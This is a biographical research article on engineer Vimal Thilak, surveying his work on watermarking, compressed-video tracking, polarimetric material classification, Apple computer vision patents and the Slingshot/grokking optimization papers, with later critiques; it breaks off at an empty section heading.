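# Vimal Thilak: career and research, from image processing to machine learning at Apple

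## Education and research in image processing, 2002–2011

Vimal Thilak is an engineer and researcher in Apple Machine Learning Research (MLR), the group that publishes the company's fundamental work on machine learning. He is best known as first author of a 2022 paper on the Slingshot Mechanism, a cycle of instability late in the training of neural networks. His publications from 2002 to 2011 are on image processing. They cover hiding marks in pictures, tracking an object through compressed video and, most extensively, identifying a material by how it polarizes light.

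Research papers are the strongest evidence for Thilak's career, since each one gives his results, his co-authors and his university or employer at the time. ML Anthology's *Thilak, Vimal*, an index of machine learning papers, has entries for him up to 2026. Patents are also first-hand sources, and Patent Leaderboard's *Vimal Thilak* lists two, from 2022 and 2024, that name him as an inventor at Apple. Thilak (2025), a post on the social network Bluesky, mentions "my colleagues in Apple MLR". Commercial profile sites fill some of the gaps, but they are less reliable because they compile their entries second-hand.

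Humantic AI's profile *Vimal Thilak* credits him with a Ph.D. from New Mexico State University. This is consistent with his 2004 and 2007 papers, which give his address as the university's Klipsch School of Electrical and Computer Engineering and suggest that he did his doctoral research in the middle of the decade. His 2002 paper gives the electrical engineering department of the University of Texas in Richardson, so he was probably a student there first.

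His name varies from record to record. One library entry for the 2002 paper misprints his first name as "Kmal", while VLDB's *ICIP 2002*, a contents list for the conference volume, has "Vimal Thilak" for the same paper. *Passive Polarimetric Imagery-Based Material Classification Robust to Illumination Source Position and Viewpoint* (Krishna, Creusere and Voelz, 2011) lists its first author as "Thilakam Vimal Thilak Krishna", with an address at the chip company NVIDIA. This is almost certainly the same man, because the co-authors, Charles Creusere and David Voelz, are the two New Mexico State researchers who wrote the 2007 polarization papers with "Vimal Thilak", and the abstract describes the same method. The bibliography site csauthors, on its page *Vimal Thilak*, also lists the 2011 paper with the watermarking, tracking and Slingshot papers, but this is weaker evidence because such lists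 can merge two people who share a name. Humantic AI's profile links the polarization researcher to the Apple engineer, describing both as one person.

### Watermarks and compressed video

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in an image and later recovered, for instance to prove ownership. In *Robust bandlimited watermarking with trellis coded modulation* (2002), Thilak and Aria Nosratinia, his co-author in the Texas department, treated watermarking as a communication problem, with the image as a noisy channel. The watermark's power is limited because it must stay invisible. Its bandwidth is limited because it must sit in the slowly varying parts of the image, since an attacker can blur away fine detail. Ordinary error correction adds extra symbols, which lowers the data rate. Trellis coded modulation instead enlarges the set of values each symbol may take and permits only certain sequences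 of them, so a decoder can pick the permitted sequence closest to what it received. Thilak and Nosratinia used it to aim for fewer bit errors at the same data rate, or more data at the same error rate. They simulated detection with and without access to the original image, and reported significant gains over conventional methods across a wide range of noise levels.

At New Mexico State he turned to surveillance video. Encoders for H.264, then a new compression standard, divide each frame into blocks and store, for many of them, a motion vector that records how far the block has shifted since an earlier frame. In *Tracking of Extended Size Targets in H.264 Compressed Video* (2004), Thilak and Creusere used the lengths of these vectors to find a moving object, which avoids the heavy computation of working from fully decompressed pictures. Their program marks pixels whose vectors fall between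 two thresholds, adjusts the thresholds to minimize the expected cost of misclassification, and groups neighbouring pixels into clusters. Because one object often breaks into several clusters, they used a probabilistic data association filter, which weights every plausible cluster by the probability that it belongs to the target. The better-known Kalman filter is designed for just one. They tested the tracker on a single 70-frame sequence, and the estimated centre of the object followed positions they had marked by hand. They assumed one target of known size and did not compare their tracker with others, so the paper shows that the method can work but does not establish how accurate it is. Sandia National Laboratories helped fund the research.

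### Identifying materials from polarized light

Light is a wave whose electric field vibrates at right angles to its path. Direct sunlight is unpolarized, meaning its vibrations have no preferred direction. A surface reflects some directions of vibration better than others, so reflected light is partly polarized. The degree of polarization depends on the material's complex index of refraction, which consists of two numbers, n for how the material bends light and k for how strongly it absorbs light. Metals typically have a large k. A camera that could measure n and k from a distance could in principle identify what an object is made of.

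Thilak worked on this with Creusere and Voelz using passive polarimetry, which means measuring the polarization of reflected light without controlling the light source. Lawrence Wolff had shown in 1990 that such measurements can distinguish metals from non-conductors. In *Material Classification Using Passive Polarimetric Imagery*, a paper for the 2007 International Conference on Image Processing (ICIP), Thilak, Creusere and Voelz set out to distinguish metals from one another and from paint. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, funded the project.

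The method begins with a model of the surface. Unpolarized light strikes a rough, flat object, which the model represents as a collection of microfacets, tiny mirrors tilted at various angles. Each mirror obeys Fresnel's equations, the standard formulas for the share of light that a smooth boundary reflects. These give one share for vibrations perpendicular to the plane of incidence (the plane that contains the incoming ray and the surface normal) and another for vibrations parallel to it. The degree of polarization, P, is the difference between the two shares divided by their sum. It runs from 0 for unpolarized light to 1 for fully polarized light. Roughness affects how many facets point the right way to reach the camera, but it scales both shares equally and cancels in the division. That leaves a formula without any roughness term:

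P(n, k, β) = 2A sin²β cos β / (A² cos²β + sin⁴β + B² cos²β)

where

A = √[(√C + D) / 2] and B = √[(√C − D) / 2]

C = 4n²k² + D² and D = n² − k² − sin²β

Here β is the angle at which light hits the facets that reflect it to the camera. It is half the angle between the source and the camera as seen from the object, or (θi + θr)/2, where θi is the angle of the incoming light and θr the angle of view, both measured from the surface normal. The letters A to D abbreviate the algebra. An aircraft can use its GPS position to calculate where the Sun is relative to it, so Thilak and colleagues treated β as known, which left n and k as the unknowns.

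With β at 60° and the published indices that the paper quotes, the formula gives a P of about 0.91 for green paint, 0.10 for copper and 0.08 for aluminium. The value for paint is far from the other two, but a little noise would hide the difference between the metals, so one reading is not enough to tell all three materials apart.

The remedy is to measure P again after the source has moved. Each new source position gives another equation in the same n and k, so three or more positions give more equations than unknowns. Because of noise, no pair of values satisfies all the equations exactly, so the program uses nonlinear least squares to find the pair that minimizes the sum of squared differences between measured and predicted P. It does this with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The resulting pair is a point on a plane with n on one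 axis and k on the other. The program compares this point with stored points for known materials, called prototypes, and assigns the label of the nearest one.

For the laboratory test, the group used a tungsten lamp, a camera behind a rotating polarizer, and a filter that passed red light around 650 nanometres. They averaged each reading over at least 100 by 100 pixels. The prototypes came from a piece of foam with flat green paint, a piece of roughened copper and a piece of roughened aluminium, all viewed at 60° while the lamp moved through a range of angles. The program then had to identify a second piece of roughened aluminium. It estimated the piece's (n, k) as (1.37, 3.97) from a view angle of 60° and (1.60, 4.34) from 50°, and labelled it aluminium both times.

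Thilak and colleagues print the estimates and the labels but not the distances between the points. Those follow from the paper's tables, and the same calculation is possible with the published handbook values in place of the measured prototypes:

| Stored point | n, k | Distance from the 60° estimate | Distance from the 50° estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, measured | 1.64, 4.56 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
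| Copper, measured | 0.54, 3.19 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Green paint, measured | 1.47, 0.47 | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Aluminium, handbook | 1.24, 6.60 | 2.63 | 2.29 |
| Copper, handbook | 0.40, 2.95 | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Green paint, handbook | 1.39, 0.34 | 3.63 | 4.01 |

At both angles, the aluminium test piece is closest to aluminium among the measured prototypes. Among the handbook values it is closest to copper, again at both angles, so the program would have mislabelled it. The cause is the low estimate of k for aluminium, which was 4.56 for the reference piece, compared with 6.60 in the handbook. The estimate for the test piece is low by a similar amount, so the two errors largely cancel when the program compares the pieces. The correct result therefore depends on prototypes that the group measured with the same apparatus, and a user could not add a new material simply by looking up its index in a book.

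The test also used only one piece of one material, seen from two angles, one of which was the angle at which the group had measured the prototypes. The group did not test the program on an unknown piece of copper or paint, so the experiment yields no error rate. These results are far too limited to support the paper's description of the approach as "highly effective for distinguishing between various targets of interest". They give some support to the more modest claim that the estimate holds fairly steady when the camera moves. Between the two view angles, the aluminium point shifted by about 0.44, roughly a quarter of the distance between the measured aluminium and copper prototypes.

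### The journal papers and later use

Thilak, Voelz and Creusere (2007) provided better evidence on that point in *Polarization-based index of refraction and reflection angle estimation for remote sensing applications*, a longer article in *Applied Optics*. It added a second stage to the procedure, in which the program puts its values of n and k back into the formula and solves for θr, the angle of view relative to the surface, which shows how the object is tilted. The article also reports simulations, in which the true answer is known and the experimenter controls the noise.

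Hyde's 2010 doctoral dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Determining the Index of Refraction of an Unknown Object*, explains this method at length and reprints its results for copper. In the laboratory, the group viewed roughened copper from 60°, 55°, 50° and 45°. The estimates of n stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 and those of k between 3.19 and 3.37, while the recovered view angle was always within half a degree of the true angle. These results are good support for using the index to label a material when the viewpoint changes, at least for copper.

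The simulation results were weaker. For a simulated copper surface with n = 0.314 and k = 3.544, three measurements at the lower noise level gave average estimates of 2.48 and 7.84. Ten measurements over a wider range of angles brought them to 0.42 and 3.77. At the higher noise level, even nineteen measurements gave 1.31 and 5.37, though the average estimate of the view angle stayed within a degree of the correct 60°. Thilak and colleagues set the variance of this noise at 1% of the largest P, which for copper was just 0.082. Taken literally, that is a standard deviation of about 0.03, or a third of the strongest signal. Metals do polarize light weakly, though, so a real sensor would face the same difficulty. The solver also sometimes converged on impossible answers, such as a negative n, and the group discarded these and restarted it. In their abstract, they sensibly call the index of refraction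 "apparent", given how far the estimates can be from the physical constant.

In 2011, Krishna and colleagues published a journal article on the classification work in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing*. The method still estimates the complex index from several passive images and uses it to classify the target. According to the article's title, it is robust to both viewpoint and source position, whereas the ICIP abstract referred more loosely to a wide range of observational geometry.

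Hyde is the clearest example of a later researcher building on the method. He called the *Applied Optics* article one of the few passive remote-sensing papers, perhaps the only one, to characterize a material, and judged that the technique performed well. His main objection to this line of work was that the researchers had used clean laboratory images and did not account for atmospheric turbulence, which blurs images taken over long distances. His own program first removes the blur. It then fits the refractive index by nonlinear least squares, much as Thilak's does, but uses a different surface model and treats roughness as another unknown. He tested it on painted aluminium and painted steel. Hyde also noted that a similar technique by Terrier and colleagues uses a more accurate reflection model, although it needs a light source whose polarization the observer controls.

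Another part of the dissertation is relevant to the hardest task in the ICIP paper. For a simpler classifier based only on the degree of polarization, Hyde grouped aluminium, copper, gold and silver into one class because all four polarize visible light so little. Thilak's approach tries to tell these metals apart by fitting data from a series of angles, and the copper simulations indicate how much good data that requires.

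Brown (2020) observed in *Optical Engineering* that passive polarimetric classifiers in general succeed only under several assumptions, such as a known surface orientation and a single light source. Thilak's method partly avoids the first assumption because it estimates the surface's tilt within the plane of incidence, but the camera must already lie in that plane. The method does assume a single source, and the object must stay still while that source moves. Outdoor measurements that use sunlight therefore require waiting for the Sun to change position.

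## Computer vision jobs and the move into research at Apple, 2008–2021

The next record of Thilak's career after the polarization papers of 2007 is a 2011 article by Krishna and colleagues, which lists him at NVIDIA in Santa Clara, California. It doesn't give his job title or dates of employment, but its digital identifier contains the year 2010, so he had probably joined the company by then. No source describes what he did between the 2007 papers and NVIDIA.

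From June 2012 the account depends on Humantic AI, whose profile lists five employers. No first-hand record confirms its dates for the first four.

| Period | Employer | Job title in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 – October 2013 | Intel | Software Engineer |
| October 2013 – March 2014 | ZACSi | Scientific Software Engineer |
| July 2014 – August 2015 | CellScope | Computer Vision Software Engineer |
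| August 2015 – April 2017 | Blippar | Senior Software Engineer/Research Scientist |
| April 2017 onwards | Apple | Engineer working on research topics |

The profile omits NVIDIA and has a gap from March to July 2014. CellScope made a smartphone attachment for looking inside the ear. Blippar made an augmented reality app that recognized objects through a phone's camera and overlaid digital content on them. Both companies needed software that interprets phone pictures, which fits Thilak's job titles, but no source ties him to a particular product at either. A GitHub account in his name holds copies of Caffe, an early deep learning library, and of tools for processing images on iPhones. These also fit the job titles, but the copies are undated and he may never have used them at work.

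He published little or nothing in this period, and csauthors lists no papers by him between 2011 and 2021. His patents are therefore the first-hand evidence for his early years at Apple.

### Two patents on recognizing places and objects

Both patents concern computer vision, and the one whose method is documented uses neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a simple curve or threshold. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match known examples. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent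 repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

Patent Leaderboard names Thilak and Oliver Thomas Ruepp as the inventors of US patent 11,238,297, "Increasing robustness of computer vision systems to rotational variation in images". It gives a grant date of 1 February 2022 but no filing date, so it is unclear how long before 2022 the work was done. Rotation is a familiar problem in computer vision. Many vision networks slide small filters across a picture, which lets them find a pattern wherever it appears, but a filter that responds to an upright shape may miss the same shape when the phone is tilted. Patent Leaderboard's page *Oliver Thomas Ruepp* lists four more Apple patents from 2022, on locating a camera, estimating its pose (its position and direction), navigation and tracking objects, so the rotation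 patent may have been meant for similar uses.

Some of Ruepp's co-inventors on those patents, Lina Paz-Perez, Chavdar Papazov and Jai Prakash, are also Thilak's co-inventors on US patent 11,875,527, Apple's *Descriptor generation and point cloud fusion*. Apple received the patent in January 2024 but filed a provisional application on 13 April 2020 and the full one on 7 April 2021, so the invention probably dates from 2020 or earlier.

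Its purpose is to work out where someone took a picture. It takes an image, for example from a phone, and outputs a set of keypoints, which are distinctive spots such as corners. Each keypoint has a descriptor, a compact numerical summary of its surroundings. A program can compare these descriptors with those in a stored 3D map to find the camera's location.

The first step is to choose the keypoints. A neural network scans the image, and one of its layers can score every pixel for "cornerness" with a fixed formula:

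R = λ₁λ₂ − k(λ₁ + λ₂)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ measure how sharply the brightness around the pixel varies in two perpendicular directions, and k is a small constant. A high R indicates a corner. If k is 0.05, for example, R is 80 at a corner where λ₁ and λ₂ are both 10, and −5 along a straight edge where one is 10 and the other is 0. In a blank area, λ₁, λ₂ and R are all near zero.

Next, the network gives each keypoint an orientation. One option in the patent uses the brightness of the patch of pixels around the point. Two sums, called moments, weight each pixel's brightness by its horizontal and vertical distance from the centre of the patch:

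m₁₀ = Σ x · brightness(x, y) and m₀₁ = Σ y · brightness(x, y)

θ = atan2(m₀₁, m₁₀)

The angle θ gives the direction from the centre of the patch towards its brighter side. If the camera tilts by 30°, θ changes by 30°. The program uses θ to cut out a normalized crop around the keypoint, so the crop looks much the same however the user held the phone. A second network then turns the crop into a descriptor.

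The patent's new idea is to use precomputed weights, which training does not change, in the layers for cornerness and orientation. According to the patent, earlier systems tried to learn these properties from examples and could be large and inaccurate. A fixed formula is normally awkward to include in a network because training has to pass gradients back through every layer. The inventors write the orientation formula as a convolution, the sliding-filter operation used in ordinary vision layers, so that gradients can pass through it. The argument for fixed weights is plausible, since a network gains nothing by learning a quantity that simple arithmetic can supply. However, the patent contains no measurements to test its statements about accuracy and efficiency.

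The second half of the text explains how to build the map. A car might drive around and capture an image every few metres, together with readings from a depth sensor. The program converts each image into a point cloud, a set of keypoints with 3D positions. The same street corner then appears in several clouds, and fusion removes the duplicates in three steps:

1. For each point, find the nearest point in another cloud.
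2. Keep only mutual pairs, in which each point is the other's nearest neighbour.
3. Merge the pair if the distance between them is below a threshold.

The merged point can take the average position of the two originals and keep the descriptors of both. A variant merges groups of three or more. The inventors prefer merging to the older practice of dividing space into small cubes and thinning out the points in each, which can leave duplicates on either side of a boundary. Fusion is in the patent's title, but the 18 claims, which define what the patent legally protects, cover only the fixed layers and the steps around them.

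### The first research papers, 2021

The first visible sign of Thilak's move into research came in July 2021, when he co-authored two papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The workshop was about overparameterization, the use of networks with far more parameters than their task seems to need. The papers and the full patent application are three months apart, and he must have begun the research before the papers came out. Humantic AI's profile lists one job title for his whole time at Apple, and the papers give his affiliation as "Apple", so neither shows when he may have changed teams.

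Thilak's co-authors on the two papers include Apple researchers who also appear in his later work. Etai Littwin, the corresponding author of one, had already published on the mathematics of very wide networks. Omid Saremi and Joshua Susskind co-authored both papers, and Susskind, a machine learning researcher, is the corresponding author of the other. Shuangfei Zhai is on the first paper only, and Apple (2022) lists a later conference paper by Zhai, Littwin and Susskind. Thilak is fourth of seven authors on one workshop paper and second of five on the other, and neither paper lists individual contributions.

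In *Implicit Acceleration and Feature Learning in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2021) studied an idealized network. Theorists often let the width of a layer, the number of values it computes, go to infinity because this simplifies the mathematics. In one common version of this limit, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel governs training. It measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The internal layers hardly change in this limit, so the network does not learn features, which are useful internal descriptions of its data. Real networks do learn features, so the theory leaves out something important.

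The paper's question was what happens if one layer stays narrow while all the others become infinitely wide. Such a layer is a bottleneck, since everything the network passes on must fit through it. Call the part before the bottleneck g and the part after it f, so that the full network is F(x) = f(g(x)). For a network with a single output, the main theorem reduces to:

dF(x)/dt = −Σᵢ [K(g(x), g(xᵢ)) + Θ(x, xᵢ) J(x)·J(xᵢ)] χᵢ

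The left side is the speed at which the output for input x changes during training. The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and χᵢ is the slope of the loss for each. K and Θ are the fixed kernels of f and g, and J measures how sensitive the output is to each value in the bottleneck. K is applied to the bottleneck's values instead of the raw inputs, and those values shift during training, so the network can learn features in the bottleneck even though both kernels are fixed. The equations also let the group simulate training exactly, with fairly little computation and without storing an infinite number of weights. The proof covers only the case in which f has one hidden layer.

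The bottleneck also made training faster. The paper's explanation comes from linear networks, which only multiply and add. Littwin and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide linear network with a bottleneck trains like a small network with two weight matrices. The simplest case, where the output is p·x, shows why this helps. If p is a single weight, gradient descent changes it at a speed set by the slope of the loss. If p is the product of two weights, a and b, the speed is that slope times (a² + b²), so learning accelerates as the weights grow. The proof covers only linear networks, and the evidence for ordinary ones is experimental.

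The group tested synthetic data, handwritten digits from MNIST, and pictures of dogs and deer from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In all three cases, the training loss fell faster with a narrow bottleneck than with none. The effect on unseen data was less consistent. On MNIST, narrower bottlenecks gave a lower test loss but not always higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, lower test loss went with higher accuracy, but the wider finite bottlenecks reached a lower test loss than the narrow ones. The group also tested ordinary finite networks whose main layers were 100,000 values wide. Their performance on MNIST improved as the bottleneck shrank, then worsened when it became extremely small.

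These experiments are better evidence for the acceleration effect than for the "improved overall performance" claimed in the abstract. Even the speed comparison has a weakness, because the group reports one learning rate per dataset for the infinite-width models. A network without a bottleneck might have trained faster at a rate chosen for it.

In *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks* (2021), Sun, Thilak and colleagues applied the same acceleration theory to a practical problem. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Its designer must choose the code's length carefully, because a code that is too short loses information and one that is too long has room for noise. The group wanted training to determine the effective length by limiting the code's rank, which is the number of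 independent directions in which the codes vary.

Li Jing, Jure Zbontar and Yann LeCun had shown in 2020 that inserting several linear layers at the bottleneck lowers the rank. This is surprising at first, because a chain of linear layers can compute nothing that a single one cannot. The chain does change how training proceeds, though. With N layers, the update along a direction of strength σ (a singular value of the layers' combined matrix) scales with:

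N σ^(2(N−1)/N)

With one layer, the factor is 1 for every direction, but with four layers, a direction of strength 1 gets an update about 32 times larger than a direction of strength 0.1. Training is therefore greedy, strengthening the dominant direction until that part of the input is well reconstructed and then moving to the next. Sun and colleagues hypothesized that training stops adding directions when only inconsistent signals, such as noise, are left.

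The 2020 method's results depended heavily on N, the number of linear layers. The rank stayed high if N was too small, and learning almost stopped if it was too large. Sun and colleagues traced this to the random starting weights, which amplify some directions more than others before training begins. They instead started with orthogonal matrices, which scale all directions equally. They also divided the learning rate by N and enlarged the updates to the linear layers enough to start the greedy process.

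They first tried this on synthetic data with 256 dimensions, of which only 8 were independent apart from noise. A plain autoencoder kept a high rank throughout, while their version settled at the correct rank and behaved almost the same for any N above 20. On MNIST, they judged the codes by using them to classify digits from 1,000 labelled examples and to generate new images. Over ten random starts, the method found ranks that worked about as well as the best ones from a direct search, without using either task to choose them. The user still had to tune the update size by raising it in steps until training broke down.

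Results on CIFAR-10 showed a more basic limit. Classification worked best with a rank between 20 and 35, whereas image generation worked best with all 128 dimensions. No single rank could suit both tasks, so a method that finds one rank automatically cannot replace deciding what the code is for. Sun and colleagues reported this result themselves and left open whether a universally best rank exists.

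## The Slingshot papers and other work on how networks train, 2022–2024

Thilak's best-known paper, *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022), appeared as a preprint in June 2022. It linked the Slingshot, an instability late in training, to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen data rises suddenly long after it has fitted its training data. Four of his five co-authors, Littwin, Zhai, Saremi and Susskind, had worked with him in 2021. The fifth was Roni Paiss. A workshop at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper. The final version, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024), came out in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Apple's page for *The Slingshot Mechanism* dates the final version to 22 April 2024.

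Between the two versions, the group removed grokking from the title and changed its claims about it. In the 2022 abstract, they wrote that grokking happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of Slingshots, and in 2024 they changed this to "predominantly". They also stopped calling this tendency of the optimizers "useful", but still called it "surprising". They kept their strongest claim, that grokking is absent without Slingshots, and broadened it. The 2022 abstract limits the claim to training without explicit regularization, meaning any added pressure towards small weights or simple solutions. The 2024 abstract applies it "even in the absence of explicit regularization", and so also to training with it, which is hard to reconcile with some of the group's own experiments from 2022.

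### Grokking and Adam

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in networks trained on small arithmetic datasets. Such a network soon gets every training example right but does no better than chance on validation examples, which it never trains on. It seems to have memorized the answers, and most people would stop training it. If training continues long enough, validation accuracy can suddenly climb to 100%.

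Most work on grokking uses Adam, the best-known adaptive optimizer. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient g, so its steps become tiny when the gradient does. Adam keeps two moving averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the parameter by

−μ · m / (√v + ε)

where μ is the step size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training, which makes no difference later.) If the gradient holds steady, m equals g and √v equals its absolute value, so they cancel and the step has length μ however small the gradient is. This stops only when the gradient gets close to ε. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ still produces 99% of a full step. With an ε of 10⁻⁵, it produces 9%.

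### The cycle and the main experiment

Thilak and colleagues tracked the norm of the last layer's weights, a single number for their overall size. A Slingshot begins some time after the network has reached perfect training accuracy, and has three stages:

1. The norm grows rapidly. The training loss stays very low, and the network's internal features hardly change.
2. The training loss spikes and the network misclassifies examples that it had previously got right. The features change quickly.
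3. The norm stops growing. Validation accuracy often jumps at about this point, and after a while the norm begins to grow again.

Their main example was division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps to 1. The network was given two numbers, a and b, as symbols with no numerical meaning and had to predict a ÷ b. It was a two-layer Transformer, the design that most language models use, with about 450,000 parameters. The group trained it with Adam at a step size of 0.001 and without weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

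Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps, along with the Slingshots. When the group varied ε, smaller values gave more cycles and earlier grokking. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no Slingshots, and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 updates. The default settings also produced both Slingshots and generalization on 18 arithmetic datasets.

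The effect appeared with Adam, AdamW (which applies weight decay separately from the gradient) and RMSProp, which, like Adam, divides by a moving average of squared gradients. It did not appear with Adagrad or with gradient descent, with or without momentum. On the division task, the group ran stochastic gradient descent for three times as many steps as Adam, at three learning rates, and saw neither Slingshots nor grokking. Adagrad is also an adaptive method, so "Adam-Family of Optimization Methods", in the title on Apple's page for *The Slingshot Effect*, is more accurate than "Adaptive Gradient Methods" in the journal's title.

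The group also found Slingshots outside arithmetic, in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, including Vision Transformers and a purely linear network. The benefit was less consistent than on arithmetic tasks. Vision Transformers usually reached their best test accuracy after the first Slingshot had begun, but with some settings they reached it earlier.

### The toy stability condition

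To explain why ε matters, the group analysed a bowl-shaped loss with constant curvature a, where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. At a distance e from the bottom, the gradient is ae. They replaced Adam with a simpler rule that has no moving averages and takes a step of μg/(|g| + ε). In one dimension, each step changes the distance to

e′ = [1 − μa / (|ae| + ε)] · e

Very near the bottom, |ae| is negligible beside ε, so the bracket is about 1 − μa/ε. The distance shrinks only if the bracket is between −1 and 1, which requires

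a < 2ε/μ

With many parameters, the condition applies to the largest curvature in any direction. At μ = 0.001, the limit on that curvature is 0.00002 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for ε = 10⁻⁵. For plain gradient descent, the limit is 2/μ, which is 2,000 at the same μ.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues had found that gradient descent on deep networks tends to raise the curvature until it reaches the stability limit. If something similar happens with Adam, a small ε would leave very little room before training becomes unstable. Thilak and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the norm grows until the curvature is too high, and the optimizer then abruptly moves the weights elsewhere. Consistent with this, raising ε removed the Slingshots, and the measured curvature along the optimizer's path peaked briefly whenever the norm stopped growing.

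This is a reason to suspect curvature, but it proves nothing about deep networks, whose curvature changes as they train. The toy rule also cannot produce a Slingshot. Each of its steps is shorter than μ and points towards the bottom, so above the limit it only moves back and forth within a distance μ of the minimum. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran the full algorithm, including its moving averages, on a simple quadratic with a small learning rate, and the loss fell steadily before rising sharply. The average v shrinks while gradients are small, which makes Adam's later steps too large. But Thilak and colleagues had observed Slingshots with both averages switched off, so this cannot account for every case. They wrote in 2022 that they "lack a satisfactory theoretical explanation".

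### Whether grokking needs Slingshots

The experiments with ε are weaker evidence for the link than they appear, because a large ε removes the spikes but also shortens every step once gradients are small. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, Adam's step is half its full size at the default ε and about a thousandth of it at 10⁻⁵. The network that failed to generalize in 500,000 updates may have been training too slowly.

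Other experiments in the 2022 paper show that networks can generalize without a clear Slingshot. With enough weight decay, the division network reached high validation accuracy quickly, and both the Slingshots and the long delay disappeared. The main text calls this training stable, but the appendix reports that the loss still fluctuated. The group also tried normalization, which fixes the length of the last layer's weights and inputs. At one scale setting, training on division was stable and validation accuracy still rose late, which the group called grokking. This result is a counterexample to the broad wording of 2024. The group suggested that keeping the weights from growing without limit may matter most.

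A later post on the forum LessWrong, *the slingshot helps with learning*, tested whether the spikes themselves help. It used sparse parity, a task in which a small network sees 40 bits and must learn that the answer depends only on whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. Over 100 training runs, the median change in the logarithm of the test loss was −0.438 across a Slingshot and −0.039 across an equally long stretch without one. If these are natural logarithms, the loss fell by about 35% and 4%. A jump of the same size in a random direction gave −0.369, or about 31%, which was not significantly different statistically from a real Slingshot. Slingshots did help in this setting, but perhaps only because any large jump would have.

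The post also gives a mechanism for networks trained with hinge loss, which is zero once every answer is right by a sufficient margin. The gradient vanishes and v decays, while weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until some answers fall short of the margin. The gradient then returns, and Adam divides it by a v that is far too small. This mechanism needs weight decay, and the author could not reproduce Slingshots without it. Thilak's main experiment used no weight decay, so something else must cause its spikes.

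### Rounding errors as the cause

The best explanation so far is a rounding error in the loss. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. If m now stands for the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds a combined score for all the others, the loss is

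log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Computers normally store these numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Once m exceeds about 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is so small that adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss then rounds to zero, and so does the gradient for the right answer, but the tiny gradients for the wrong answers remain nonzero. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this Softmax Collapse. In their experiments on modular addition without weight decay, generalization stopped when the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers. A replacement for softmax that avoids the error led to grokking without any regularization. They concluded that Slingshots are not necessary for grokking, but did not establish what causes them.

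Liu, Cao and colleagues made that connection in *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026). They repeated most of the 2022 experiments and found that computing only the loss in 64 bits removed the spikes. According to their analysis, the gradients for all the answers should sum to zero, but rounding error prevents this. The last layer's average weights and the average features then push each other in opposite directions, and both grow exponentially. Eventually some margins fall back below the threshold and the missing gradient reappears. Adam's v has become tiny by then, so the typical update in the last layer jumps from about 0.00001 to 0.0004. When Liu and colleagues forced the gradients to sum to zero, the spikes disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the curvature measurements because they changed the suspected cause directly. They did not repeat the experiment on linear networks, and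 one of their own architectures, ResNet18, never showed spikes.

Liu and colleagues also confirmed the original observation. On modular division, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggested that the spikes help the network escape poor solutions.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, tested the benefit of Slingshots by rewriting the loss to avoid the rounding error. Slingshots vanished, and the networks generalized better. For a + b modulo 31 with weight decay, test accuracy averaged 94% with the standard loss and 100% with the corrected one. For a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy was the same with both losses up to 61%. A spike then cut it to 23% with the standard loss, while it rose to 85% with the corrected one.

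These results are the most serious challenge to the idea that Slingshots help, though neither network had the layer normalization that Barron and colleagues attribute to Thilak's set-up. Layer normalization rescales a layer's values to a standard size, so larger weights before it do not change the output but make each update relatively smaller. Barron and colleagues argue that a spike in such a network enlarges the weights and so acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate, which can help. This would explain the benefit Thilak's group saw, but the two comparisons do not test it.

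The later work supports Thilak's observation that Slingshots and grokking often coincide when nothing else limits the weights. It counts against the claims that grokking requires Slingshots and that Slingshots are a natural property of adaptive optimizers. Adam makes the spikes large, but an error in the arithmetic triggers them in the networks that Liu and Barron tested.

The spikes may also be rare in ordinary training, where each step uses a small random batch of examples. Liu and colleagues point out that this randomness makes it unlikely that every example is past the threshold at once, except in very regular tasks such as modular arithmetic. In a language model they trained, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. But Thilak's group saw several Slingshots in a network trained on photographs in batches of 512, using all 50,000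 CIFAR-10 training images.

### Vanishing gradients in language models

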